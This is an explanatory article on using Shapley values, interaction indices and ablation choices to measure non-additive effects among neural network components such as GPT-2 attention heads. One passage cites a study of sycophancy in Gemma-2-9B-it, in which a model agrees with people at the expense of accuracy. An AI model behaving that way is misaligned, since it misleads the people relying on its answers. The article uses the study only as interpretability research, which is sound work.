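# Shapley values and interaction indices for measuring non-additivity among neural network components

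## What it means for component effects to be non-additive

To find out how a trained neural network does something, researchers often disable components and measure how much worse the network performs. The effects are non-additive when disabling two components together causes a different loss in performance from the sum of their individual losses, which is often the case. Two measures from cooperative game theory help to quantify this. A component's Shapley value is its share of the network's performance, calculated by averaging its contribution over the orders in which the components could be switched on. An interaction index is a single number for the joint effect of a pair or larger group of components.

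### Components, ablation and the value function

A component is any part of a network that researchers can disable separately. It may be a single neuron, a whole layer (one stage of the computation) or a group of such parts. In much recent work, which concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the usual component is the attention head, which moves information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Each head adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which all later layers take as input. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to define a unit as anything that adds its own contribution to the residual stream and that an experimenter can set to zero.

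Ablation replaces a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input, commonly zero or the component's average output. The choice of value affects the results.

Suppose a study concerns a set N of n components, each of which can be left working or ablated. A coalition S is a set of components left working, so there are 2ⁿ possible coalitions. The value function v gives the outcome measured for each coalition when the other components in N are ablated, so v(N) is the performance of the intact network. The outcome can be any numerical measurement. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) used ten attention heads in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a task where the model reads a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The outcome was based on the logit difference,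 which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, before conversion to probabilities. Ten heads give 1,024 coalitions, few enough to test them all.

The vocabulary comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can earn by working together. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) presents the standard definition for a machine-learning audience, in which the empty coalition must earn zero. But a network usually has a nonzero score even with every component under study ablated. Analysts can subtract that score from every entry without changing the quantities of interest, because those are all differences between entries.

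Experimenters mostly think in terms of harm, so it helps to have a second function. The damage D(M) is the loss in value when they ablate the set M from the intact network:

D(M) = v(N) − v(N without M).

Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens call this damage function the dual of v in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*. If the empty coalition has value zero, the dual of the dual is v again, so a full table of damages and a full table of values contain the same information.

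### Why the sum of single damages matters

If every component contributed separately, the damage from ablating two of them would equal the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. Interlocking components should break this rule, but it is easy to guess wrongly whether the joint damage will be smaller or larger than the sum. Suppose two heads form a chain, where the first finds a name and the second copies it to the output. Ablating either one loses the whole answer, and ablating both loses that same answer, so the joint damage is only half the sum. If a head instead has a spare that can do the same job, ablating either one does nothing, but ablating both loses the answer, so the joint damage is larger than the sum.

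Additivity therefore seems to test whether a network's components contribute separately or work together as a mechanism. How well it does so is debatable, because a later stage that both contributions pass through can also make their effects non-additive.

There is reason to expect non-additive effects in transformers, even though the heads' outputs are summed in the residual stream. The later layers that read this sum are nonlinear, so the effect of one change to the stream can depend on what other changes are present. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives this nonlinearity as the source of the cross-component interactions that appear when an experimenter alters several components at once.

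### The mixed difference

Let i and j be two components, and let T be any set of other components that are also working. The mixed difference of i and j, given T, is

v(T+i+j) − v(T+i) − v(T+j) + v(T).

When j works, i adds v(T+i+j) − v(T+j). When j does not work, i adds v(T+i) − v(T). The mixed difference is the first quantity minus the second, and swapping i and j does not change it.

Two components are complements if their mixed difference is positive, meaning each adds more when the other works, and substitutes if it is negative, meaning each adds less. If it is zero, neither changes what the other adds, at least for the surrounding set T. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal interpret the signs the same way, as complementarity and redundancy, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*.

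Calling two components "substitutes" describes only the arithmetic of their effects, and the two need not do the same job. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, reanalysed experiments in which biologists had destroyed pairs of sensory neurons in a nematode worm with a laser and scored how well it reached attractive chemicals. For three of the four attractants they examined, the neuron pairs ASE and ASH had a negative interaction, averaged over the states of the other neurons. ASE was the most important pair for reaching the chemical, while ASH had a negative contribution, meaning that on average the worm did better without it. Kaufman and colleagues infer that each pair suppresses the other, which is the natural interpretation and is different from the pairs being redundant.

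The mixed difference connects directly to the experiment of ablating one component, then the other, then both. Start from the intact network and let T be everything except i and j. Then

D(i) = v(T+i+j) − v(T+j)

D(j) = v(T+i+j) − v(T+i)

D(i,j) = v(T+i+j) − v(T).

Subtracting the single damages from the joint one gives

D(i,j) − D(i) − D(j) = −v(T+i+j) + v(T+i) + v(T+j) − v(T),

which is minus the mixed difference with everything else working. Substitutes therefore produce super-additive damage, greater than the sum of the single damages, and complements produce sub-additive damage, smaller than the sum. The reversal of sign is a standing source of confusion, since a paper may report either quantity under the name "interaction". *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), for example, reports joint damage minus the two single damages and notes that this is the negative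 of the interaction term in its own theory. The values it measured, for pairs of components in different layers of a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters, were large enough to matter.

### A three-head example

In a toy network with three heads, head C supplies information that the task needs, and heads A and B can each deliver it to the output. The network succeeds (value 1) when head C and at least one of A and B work. Otherwise it fails (value 0).

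| Heads working | Heads ablated | Value v | Damage D |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C | 0 | 1 |
| A | B, C | 0 | 1 |
| B | A, C | 0 | 1 |
| C | A, B | 0 | 1 |
| A, B | C | 0 | 1 |
| A, C | B | 1 | 0 |
| B, C | A | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, C | none | 1 | 0 |

Ablating either A or B alone does no damage, but ablating both does damage of 1. With head C working, the mixed difference of A and B is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, so they are substitutes and their joint damage exceeds the sum of their single damages by 1. With head C ablated, the mixed difference is 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0, because A and B have no information to deliver.

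The mixed difference of A and C depends on whether B is working. With B ablated, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and the two heads are complements because neither achieves anything alone. Ablating A, C or both then does the same damage, 1, which is sub-additive. With B working, the mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0. An experimenter who starts only from the intact network would find that the damages add (0 + 1 = 1) and might conclude that the two heads do not interact, although A is useless without C. A pair can therefore have several mixed differences, one for each set T, and interaction indices average over them.

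GPT-2 contains something close to heads A and B. On the task with Mary and John, three "name-mover" heads help write the correct name to the output, and Gong and colleagues report that ablating all three changes the logit difference by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. Eight backup heads compensate for the loss. This tendency of later components to repair part of the damage from an ablation is called self-repair. Ablating the three primary heads and the eight backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

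### Where the measures come from

Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earns among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In 1959, John Harsanyi introduced the dividend of a coalition, which is the part of its worth that no smaller coalition inside it accounts for. Fujimoto and colleagues write that the first index of interaction between two players is probably Guillermo Owen's, and that Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later. Michel Grabisch then extended it from pairs to groups of any size. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, started from a short list of required properties and derived indices that extend the Shapley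 value and the closely related Banzhaf value. Most early users were decision analysts, who wanted to know how criteria such as price and quality combine in a judgement.

Neuroscientists arrived at the same mathematics by studying lesions, injuries to nervous tissue that reveal what the tissue did. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, questioned whether the traditional method of lesioning one element at a time was adequate even for simple neuronal systems. Alon Keinan and colleagues, in *Fair attribution of functional contribution in artificial and biological networks* (2004), introduced a method that treats the elements of a nervous system as players and its performance as their earnings. They tried it on a model of the circuit that controls swimming in the lamprey and on experiments that reversibly cooled parts of cats' brains. Keinan,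 Sandbank and colleagues (2006), in *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value*, applied it to artificial neural networks that serve as controllers. The best-known early application in deep learning is *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020), which studied filters, units that each detect one pattern anywhere in an image. It found that removing just the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values effectively destroyed the accuracy of the image classifier Inception-v3. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) applied the lesion method to all the neurons and connections of one network. Researchers also still use the method to study people, as in *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, which treats 150 brain areas as the players.

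### What single-component attribution assumes

Much interpretability research still scores components one at a time. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in a post on work they did mostly at the research group Redwood Research, object that this hides an assumption: "If you aren't measuring interactions, notice that you are assuming they are 0".

Any function of several inputs equals its average, plus a term for each input alone, plus a term for each pair, and so on up to a term for all the inputs together. Scoring inputs one at a time measures only the single-input terms, so the scores account for the function only if the other terms are negligible. The same holds for network components, since a component's output is an input to whatever comes after it.

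*Generalized Wick Decompositions* (2023), the mathematical companion to the post, defines the terms. For a function f with current inputs x₀ and y₀, and with replacements X and Y drawn independently of each other, the pair term comes to

f(x₀, y₀) − E[f(x₀, Y)] − E[f(X, y₀)] + E[f(X, Y)],

where E denotes the average over the draws. This is the mixed difference again, with a random draw from other inputs as the form of ablation. If f adds its inputs, the term is zero. If f multiplies them, the term is (x₀ − E[X])(y₀ − E[Y]), which is large when both inputs are far from their averages.

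MacLeod and colleagues give two examples in which scoring each input separately is misleading. A classifier that decides whether a long sentence is in French will still answer "French" if one word is replaced with an English one, so every word scores about zero even though the words together determine the answer. In an exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, changing the second input raises or lowers the output depending on the first, so no single score for the second input is right in both cases. Heads A and B in the three-head network are like the words in the French sentence, because their single damages are zero, the same as those of a head that does nothing. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, in which case no score that uses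 only these measurements of the intact network can distinguish them.

To detect interactions without measuring every one, MacLeod and colleagues suggest ablating a set of heads together and comparing the result with the sum of the effects of ablating each head alone. A mismatch proves that some interaction exists but doesn't show which heads are responsible. Interactions of opposite sign can cancel, so a match is weaker evidence that there are none.

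The argument shows that the assumption is there, but not how much harm it does. Sometimes it does little. Vaidvanathan and colleagues discuss a 2020 study of gender bias by Jesse Vig and colleagues, who explicitly assumed no interaction between a component and the rest of the network and whose measurements supported the assumption. The paired prompts in that study differed by one pronoun, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction must be small when the change of input barely moves the activations, provided the later layers are not too sharply curved. They found that the assumption held less well on the task with Mary and John, where the prompts differed more. Replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small with those from a different prompt lowered the logit difference by 3.68, which was less than the drop from replacing only the 26 heads of the known circuit.

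## Choosing the components and the outcome to measure

The mixed difference combines four values of v. An experimenter defines v by choosing which components to study, how to treat the rest of the network, which prompts to use and what to measure in the output. All of these choices affect the size of an interaction, and several can reverse its sign.

### The components under study and the rest of the network

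GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, which process each position in the text separately. With all 156 as players, there would be 2¹⁵⁶ coalitions, so studies use fewer components or an approximation. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses the 12 heads of a single layer, which already form 4,096 coalitions, and an approximation based on single heads and pairs.

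Experimenters must also choose a state for the components outside the chosen set. They usually leave these components working, which allows them to compensate for whatever is missing. In the three-head network, a study of A and C that left B working would find that A contributes nothing.

The effect can be large in a real model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues divided the heads of GPT-2 small into the 26 that earlier researchers had identified as the circuit for the task with Mary and John, and the other 118. Ablating the circuit while the other heads worked lowered the logit difference by 4.75, compared with the 3.68 already mentioned for ablating all the heads. Ablating the other heads while the circuit worked lowered it by 1.44. Once the other heads are ablated, ablating the circuit as well lowers it by only 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24. A game among the 26 circuit heads therefore divides a total of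 4.75 if the heads outside the game are left working, or 2.24 if they are ablated.

By the same figures, the other heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit works and lower it by about 1.08 when it doesn't. The mixed difference of the two groups is therefore about 2.52, which makes them complements.

### How finely to divide the network

Heads are convenient units, but others are possible. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) also divides GPT-2 small into 32,491 edges, each of which carries one component's output to another component's input. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides a single head, treating its query, key and value inputs as the players. The query and key inputs determine which words the head attends to, and the value input determines what it copies from them. Each coalition is measured by giving its inputs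 activations from the original prompt and the remaining inputs activations from an altered prompt. Three players require only eight measurements, one per coalition, and their Shapley values sum to the head's total importance.

Another option is to split each component by its position in the text. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) did this for prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a later year. The circuits it found were about as faithful as those that ignored position but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Faithfulness here is the share of the full model's performance that a circuit keeps when everything outside it is ablated.

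Merging components into one player hides any interaction between them. If an experimenter treats heads A and B of the three-head network as one player, the network succeeds only when that player and C both work. The two players are complements, and the game no longer includes the fact that A and B can replace each other. Merging also raises the combined Shapley value of A and B from 1/3 to 1/2. When they are separate players, C completes a working set in four of the six possible orders and so receives 2/3 of the credit, leaving 1/3 for A and B.

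How the network is divided also affects measurements on real circuits. The researchers who found the Mary-and-John circuit reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference when they ablated whole heads at particular positions. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the score changed when the experimenters ablated edges instead, or ablated at every position. Ablating edges at specific positions, which the paper describes as closest to the original hypothesis, gave a median well over 100%, so on a typical prompt the circuit alone had a larger logit difference than the whole model. Interactions are calculated from the values of many coalitions, so they can change too.

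### One prompt or an average

Most studies average v over a set of prompts. A mixed difference only adds and subtracts values of v, so the mixed difference of the average equals the average of the mixed differences, and interactions with opposite signs on different prompts cancel.

Two heads can interact in opposite ways on two kinds of prompt. On the first kind, either head alone can produce the answer, so the mixed difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. On the second kind, only both heads together can produce it, so the mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. If the two kinds are equally common, the averaged values are 0 with neither head, 0.5 with either one alone and 1 with both, the same as for two heads that each contribute half and never interact.

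*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that faithfulness on the Mary-and-John task was systematically higher when the repeated name came first ("John and Mary … John gave") than when it came second. An average over prompts can still be representative. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that for 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs, ablating all the heads hurt performance less than ablating the circuit alone, as it did on average.

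Percentages of the intact model's score also depend on whether we average or divide first. If the intact model scores 1 and 3 on two prompts and the ablated model scores 1 and 1.5, the mean of the two percentages is 75%, but the ratio of the two means is 62.5%. Averaging raw differences avoids this problem.

An average over prompts is appropriate for measuring how the components affect performance on the task as a whole. For questions about mechanism, it is safer to compute the mixed difference for each prompt and look at the spread. Taking the mean absolute value prevents positive and negative differences from cancelling, but noise inflates the result because random errors no longer cancel either.

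### Interactions depend on the scale

Two heads can interact on one scale and not on another. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, so that the probability of the right one is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the logit difference. If two heads each add 2 to x regardless of what the other does, their mixed difference is always zero in logits but generally nonzero in probability.

If x is 0 with both heads ablated, the probability is 0.50. Restoring either head raises it to 0.88, and restoring both raises it to 0.98. The second head raises the probability less than the first, so the mixed difference is −0.28. If x starts at −4 instead, the three probabilities are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, and the mixed difference is +0.28. The heads are therefore substitutes in the first case and complements in the second, even though each head adds the same amount to x in both.

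| Outcome | x starts at −4 | x starts at −2 | x starts at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | +0.28 | 0 | −0.28 |
| Logarithm of probability | −0.46 | −0.87 | −0.46 |

When the outcome is the logarithm of the probability, these heads are substitutes whatever the starting value, because the curve bends downwards everywhere. In general, if two components add small amounts a and b to x and the outcome is g(x), the mixed difference is approximately ab·g″(x), where g″ is the second derivative of g.

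Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a version of this for transformers. They consider the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it, when the input changes from one prompt to another. If δ_M and δ_B are the resulting changes in the component's output and in the bypass, the interaction is

δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the average curvature of the function that leads from the residual stream to the outcome. That function includes the network's later layers and also the experimenter's own formula for the outcome, so some of the measured curvature may come from the formula.

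Some interactions remain under any increasing rescaling of the outcome. Such a rescaling preserves order, so a component that raises the outcome in one context and lowers it in another will still do so afterwards. For example, the 118 heads outside the Mary-and-John circuit raise the average logit difference when the circuit is working and lower it when the circuit is ablated, so no increasing function of that average can make the two effects equal. Most interactions are less robust. When both components help in every context, a different scale may remove the interaction. One way to investigate this is to fit one common nonlinearity to all the measurements.

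### Why KL divergence creates interactions

Many studies measure damage by how much an ablation changes the model's whole output distribution. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives to token i (a word or piece of a word) and qᵢ is the probability after ablation. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

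Gong and colleagues show how it behaves for small changes. Let a be the list of changes that an ablation makes to the logits, one per token. Then

KL ≈ ½ aᵀFa, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

The Fisher matrix F gives more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability. Adding the same constant to every logit does not affect the result, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Because the formula is quadratic, doubling a small change roughly quadruples the divergence.

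Now suppose that two ablations make the changes a and b and that ablating both components makes exactly the change a + b. In logits there is no interaction. But expanding the square gives

½(a + b)ᵀF(a + b) − ½aᵀFa − ½bᵀFb = aᵀFb.

The joint damage differs from the sum by the covariance of the two changes under the intact model's probabilities. The damage is super-additive if the changes shift the output in similar directions and sub-additive if they shift it in opposite directions. The joint damage is twice the sum for two identical changes and zero for two exactly opposite ones, so ratios of joint to summed damage anywhere between 0 and 2 can arise without any interaction in the logits.

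*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with people at the expense of accuracy, in Gemma-2-9B-it. Jain and colleagues ablated attention heads in pairs and compared the joint KL divergence with the sum of the individual ones. For one pair in layer 22, the joint divergence was 0.032 and the sum was 0.018, a ratio of 1.74. They called this pair synergistic, and called pairs with ratios as low as 0.16 strongly redundant. Under the definitions used here, these labels are reversed, because super-additive damage means the heads are substitutes. The heads may well interact, but similar or opposing changes that simply add could also produce ratios like these. All six listed ratios fall between 0 and 2, the range the quadratic formula allows for additive changes, and the divergences are small enough for that formula to be a reasonable guide.

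Subtracting before measuring size fixes this problem. Gong and colleagues define the interaction of two components as the joint change in the logits minus the two single changes, which gives one number per token. They then use F to measure the size of this interaction. If the logit changes add, the interaction is zero whatever their directions. Because a size has no sign, it shows how much two components interact but not whether they are substitutes or complements.

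### Accuracy and other thresholds

Accuracy on a single prompt changes only when the model's output crosses a threshold. Suppose the two heads each add 2 to x, and the answer counts as right when x is above 0. If x starts at −3, neither head alone is enough but both together are, so the mixed difference is +1. If x starts at −1, either head is enough, and the mixed difference is −1. If x starts at −5 or 1, the heads never change the answer, and the mixed difference is 0. Averaging over many prompts makes accuracy change more gradually, but the result still depends on how many prompts lie near the threshold.

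An outcome with a threshold, such as whether a model's answer flips, can hide much of what single components contribute. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour the object usually is. In Qwen-VL 7B, they identified 21 heads that help the model answer from general knowledge ("red") instead of from the picture ("blue"). They set the heads' outputs to zero at the last text position in 212 examples that the intact model had answered correctly. Ablating all 21 heads flipped 68.4% of the answers, while ablating the most effective single head flipped only 9.4%. Of the answers flipped by ablating all 21, 85.5% did not flip under any single ablation.

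This looks like strong redundancy, and Lietzow and colleagues treat it that way. But they also found that even where the effect was spread over many heads, single ablations lowered the correct answer's lead over its rival by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. Additive losses of this size could explain the flips. If the correct answer leads by 5 logits and each of 21 heads contributes 0.5, ablating one head leaves the answer unchanged, while ablating all 21 lowers the lead by 10.5 and flips the answer. The flip rates show that no single head decides most of these answers. Testing whether the heads compensate for each other would require comparing the group's effect on the lead with the sum of the individual effects.

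In PaliGemma 3B, by contrast, ablating one head flipped 58.7% of the answers, and only 35.3% of the examples that flipped when the group was ablated did not flip under any single-head ablation. The models may differ in redundancy, or PaliGemma may just have one large contribution where Qwen-VL has many small ones.

The choice of faithfulness threshold can also reverse a comparison between models. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* compared the circuits of a standard model and one trained to resist adversarial inputs. At 70% faithfulness the standard model did better, and at 85% the two tied. At 95% the standard model needed 16,000 edges and the adversarially trained model needed 2,000.

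### Other meanings of "no interaction"

Geneticists face the same problem when they ask whether two mutations interact. They need a null model, which is a rule for predicting the combined effect of two mutations from the effect of each, and they count any deviation from the prediction as an interaction. *Predicting genetic interactions from Boolean models of biological networks* (Calzone, Barillot and Zinovyev, 2015) compares four such rules on simulated cell-signalling networks, with each mutant's result expressed as a fraction of the result without mutations.

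We can do the same with ablations. Suppose that ablating one head leaves 0.5 of the original logit difference, ablating another leaves 0.6, and ablating both leaves 0.3.

| Null model | Formula | Predicted | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | x + y − 1 | 0.10 | +0.20 |
| Multiplicative | xy | 0.30 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | log₂((2ˣ − 1)(2ʸ − 1) + 1) | 0.28 | +0.02 |
| Minimum | min(x, y) | 0.50 | −0.20 |

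Calzone and colleagues give the additive rule as x + y. When x and y are fractions of the intact network's value, that rule predicts 2 for two mutations that change nothing, so the rule in the table is x + y − 1. The last column is then the mixed difference, measured from the intact network and divided by v(N).

The multiplicative rule assumes that each ablation removes a fixed fraction of what remains. It amounts to taking the mixed difference of log v, so it fails if the outcome can be zero or negative, as a logit difference can. The minimum rule assumes that the larger of the two losses determines the result, which suits a chain. If ablating either of two heads in a chain loses the whole answer, the heads are complements under the additive rule but do not interact under the minimum rule.

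Calzone and colleagues choose whichever rule best correlates with the observed double mutants. The best rule varied with the network, the trait they measured and the starting conditions, although the logarithmic rule was the best or close to it in most simulations. This procedure is sensible if most pairs do not interact, but if most do, as might happen when many heads feed the same later stage, the best-fitting rule will absorb part of the interaction the researcher is looking for.

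Differences in scale do not explain every disagreement between outcomes. Calzone and colleagues cite a model of yeast metabolism in which mutations that aggravate each other's effects on one trait alleviate each other's effects on another. Similarly, two measurements of a language model's output, such as the score for one name and the probabilities of all tokens, can depend on different parts of the computation.

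### Which outcome to use

The logit difference is usually the best starting point for measuring interactions. Contributions that add in the logits also add in the logit difference, and its sign shows whether a contribution helps or hurts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that replace a component's output with one from another run, recommends relying on it most when measures disagree. However, it compares only two answers, so it misses an ablation that makes the model prefer a third. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) also notes that a partial network can have a larger logit difference than the full model, so a higher score in a circuit search need not mean a closer match. Its search performed worse with logit difference than with KL divergence.

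Probability is easier to relate to behaviour, since it measures how likely the model is to give the right answer. But it compresses differences near 0 and 1. If the probability is already close to zero, a component that works against the right answer has little effect on it. This may explain why probability can overlook negative components, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns. The same paper used both measures to locate factual recall in GPT-2 XL, and probability put more emphasis on the last token of the subject's name.

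KL divergence covers the whole output and doesn't require choosing an answer, so it suits ordinary text. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses it, along with accuracy and the probability of the correct token, to judge whether a circuit reproduces the model. *Copy Suppression* (2023) points out that KL divergence is linear in the log-probabilities after ablation. It is not linear in the logits, because each log-probability depends on all of them. *Copy Suppression* also notes that if the correct token is very unlikely, a head can change that token's logit, and so the model's prediction error, with almost no effect on the divergence. KL divergence also counts every departure from the intact model as damage, so it doesn't distinguish ablations that improve the answer from those that make it worse.

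Papers disagree on whether to measure a thresholded outcome or a graded score. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* regards agreement on the next token as better grounded in behaviour than a graded score. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) prefers the change in logit difference to the fraction of flipped answers because it better reflects how well an intervention works. The case for a graded score is stronger when measuring interactions, because a threshold easily turns additive effects into non-additive ones. Accuracy is still the right measure for testing whether losing two components together will make a system fail.

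The outcome can also be measured inside the network. *How to use and interpret activation patching* suggests internal measurements such as a name-mover head's attention to the correct name. An interaction that already appears there cannot come from converting logits into probabilities. An experimenter who saves the logits for every coalition and prompt can compute all the output measures without rerunning the network, which is the step that takes the most compute, and see which interactions keep the same sign across them.

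## Choosing what replaces an ablated component

When an experimenter ablates a head, later layers still need an input in place of its output, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement value. This choice can enlarge an interaction, remove it or reverse its sign, as can the choice of prompts and outcome.

### Two components that multiply

Suppose two components output the numbers a and b, and the network multiplies them, so that v = a·b. On the current input, a = 3 and b = 2. If ablation replaces a with a₀ and b with b₀, the mixed difference is

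ab − ab₀ − a₀b + a₀b₀ = (a − a₀)(b − b₀).

| Replacement values | Both work | Only a works | Only b works | Neither works | Mixed difference | Shapley values of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ = 0, b₀ = 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 and 3 |
| a₀ = 3, b₀ = 1 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 and 3 |
| a₀ = 4, b₀ = 1 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 4 | −1 | −1.5 and 3.5 |

The network and the input are the same in every row. With zero as the replacement, the two components are strong complements. In the second row, a₀ equals the first component's current output, so ablating that component changes nothing and it can't interact with anything. In the third row, ablation raises the first component's output, and the two components are substitutes.

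A neutral replacement would be a value at which the component contributes nothing. A product has no such value because, in the formula, the component looks inert on inputs where a = a₀ and active on all others, whatever a₀ is. A sum gives zero for every choice of a₀ and b₀. A single zero, as in the second row, is therefore weak evidence that two components contribute separately, but a zero that persists across many replacements is much stronger evidence.

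The effect of replacing a component's output with zero depends on how the network encodes its numbers. Suppose the first component output a + 10 and the next layer subtracted the 10. The network would compute the same function, but setting that output to zero would amount to a₀ = −10, and with b₀ = 0 the mixed difference would be 26 instead of 6. Always replacing with zero therefore violates a property that Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list as desirable in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, which is that a feature's zero point and units should not affect its credit. For example, a model's reliance on temperature should not depend on whether we use Celsius or Fahrenheit.

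They also conclude more broadly that the Shapley value is unique only for a given v. A well-known theorem shows that it is then the only division of credit with certain properties. But different ways of switching features off produce different functions v, and therefore different Shapley values, and sometimes there is no compelling reason to prefer one baseline to another.

### How each ablation works

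Whatever the replacement, the program overwrites the output of each ablated component as the network runs, usually at every position in the text. Later components then compute their outputs from the altered residual stream.

An attention head's result has to be overwritten before the output projection, the matrix that mixes the results of all the heads in a layer. After the projection, no slice of the layer's output belongs to a single head, so interactions calculated by overwriting slices there would not be interactions between heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared zeroing such a slice with zeroing a head's own result before the projection. On a copying task, the two sets of head effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

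Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the current input. Spoofing is the harm from false information the replacement introduces. This information can make the network respond as if to a different input, or it can conflict with the working components and create a combination that never occurred in training.

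Their example is a classifier that relies on one component to distinguish two inputs and is always certain of its answer. If the information disappeared, we would expect the classifier to give each answer a probability of 0.5, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong answer and the divergence is infinite.

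**Zero ablation** sets a component's output to zero, so an ablated head adds nothing to the residual stream. The resulting drop in performance measures how much the model depends on everything the component writes, including the part that is the same for every input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average, and zero ablation removes both. Later layers were trained with the average present, so removing it can push the residual stream outside its usual range even if the head carries no information about the prompt. Zeroing a neuron is often less drastic because many neurons are inactive much of the time.

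Zero would be close to a real "off" signal in a network trained with dropout, which sets random components to zero during training. However, Li and Janson expect dropout to spread the same computation over many components, which would change the interactions the experimenter wants to measure.

**Mean ablation** replaces the component's output with its average over many prompts, usually calculated separately for each position. The damage then reflects only what varies between prompts. If the answer to every prompt is a name, the average still contains whatever makes the network produce a name rather than some other word. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* therefore recommends zero ablation to researchers who want their Mary-and-John circuit to include the mechanism that decides the answer is a name, and mean ablation to those who want only the mechanism that chooses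 which name.

An average activation can be an unusual state. If a head writes a different name on each prompt, its average is a blend of names, which it never writes on any one prompt. Averages can also leak information. Li and Janson's Mary-and-John prompts had different lengths, so the average at the last position of the longest prompt would have been that prompt's own activation. They avoided this by pooling all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

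**Resample ablation** replaces the component's output with its output on another prompt, drawn at random, and averages the outcome over many draws. It measures how much performance drops when the component carries information about the wrong prompt. Each replacement is a value the component really produces, but it can conflict with the information that unablated components carry about the current prompt. A common variant, counterfactual ablation, reduces such conflicts by taking the replacement from an edited copy of the current prompt, such as the same sentence with different names.

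Mean ablation averages a component's activations and then runs the rest of the network once, while resampling runs the rest of the network on each sampled activation and averages the outcomes. The two methods give the same result if the outcome is linear in the component's output.

**Optimal ablation**, which Li and Janson introduced, uses the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argminₐ E[L(network with the component set to a, intact network)],

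where L is a loss that compares the two outputs and E is the average over prompts. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. The resulting damage estimates how well the rest of the network could do without any information from this component about the current prompt. Any other replacement drawn independently of the prompt does at least as much damage on average, because it is a mixture of constants and none of them beats a*. The excess damage must therefore come from spoofing.

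A fitted constant does not eliminate spoofing, since every value the component could take may convey something to the later layers. The fitting also does not keep the constant close to the component's usual outputs. For attention heads, Li and Janson fit the constant before the output projection, so that it at least stays within the part of the residual stream that the head can write to.

The loss used to fit the replacement constant should measure distance from the intact network's output. Fitting the constant to maximise the logit difference could make the ablation improve the answer. It is safer to fit the constant by minimising KL divergence and then record the logit difference.

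### Full ablation and partial suppression

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. All four main methods are total when the experimenter replaces the component's whole output. Counterfactual ablation is not total, because the edited prompt shares most of its words with the original. Adding noise to a component's output is not total either, because part of the original signal survives.

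An experimenter can also suppress a component by a chosen amount. If A(x) is its normal output and a₀ the replacement, the suppressed output is

αA(x) + (1 − α)a₀,

where α = 1 leaves the component intact and α = 0 is full ablation. If the two components in the product keep shares α and β of their outputs, the mixed difference becomes

(1 − α)(1 − β)(a − a₀)(b − b₀).

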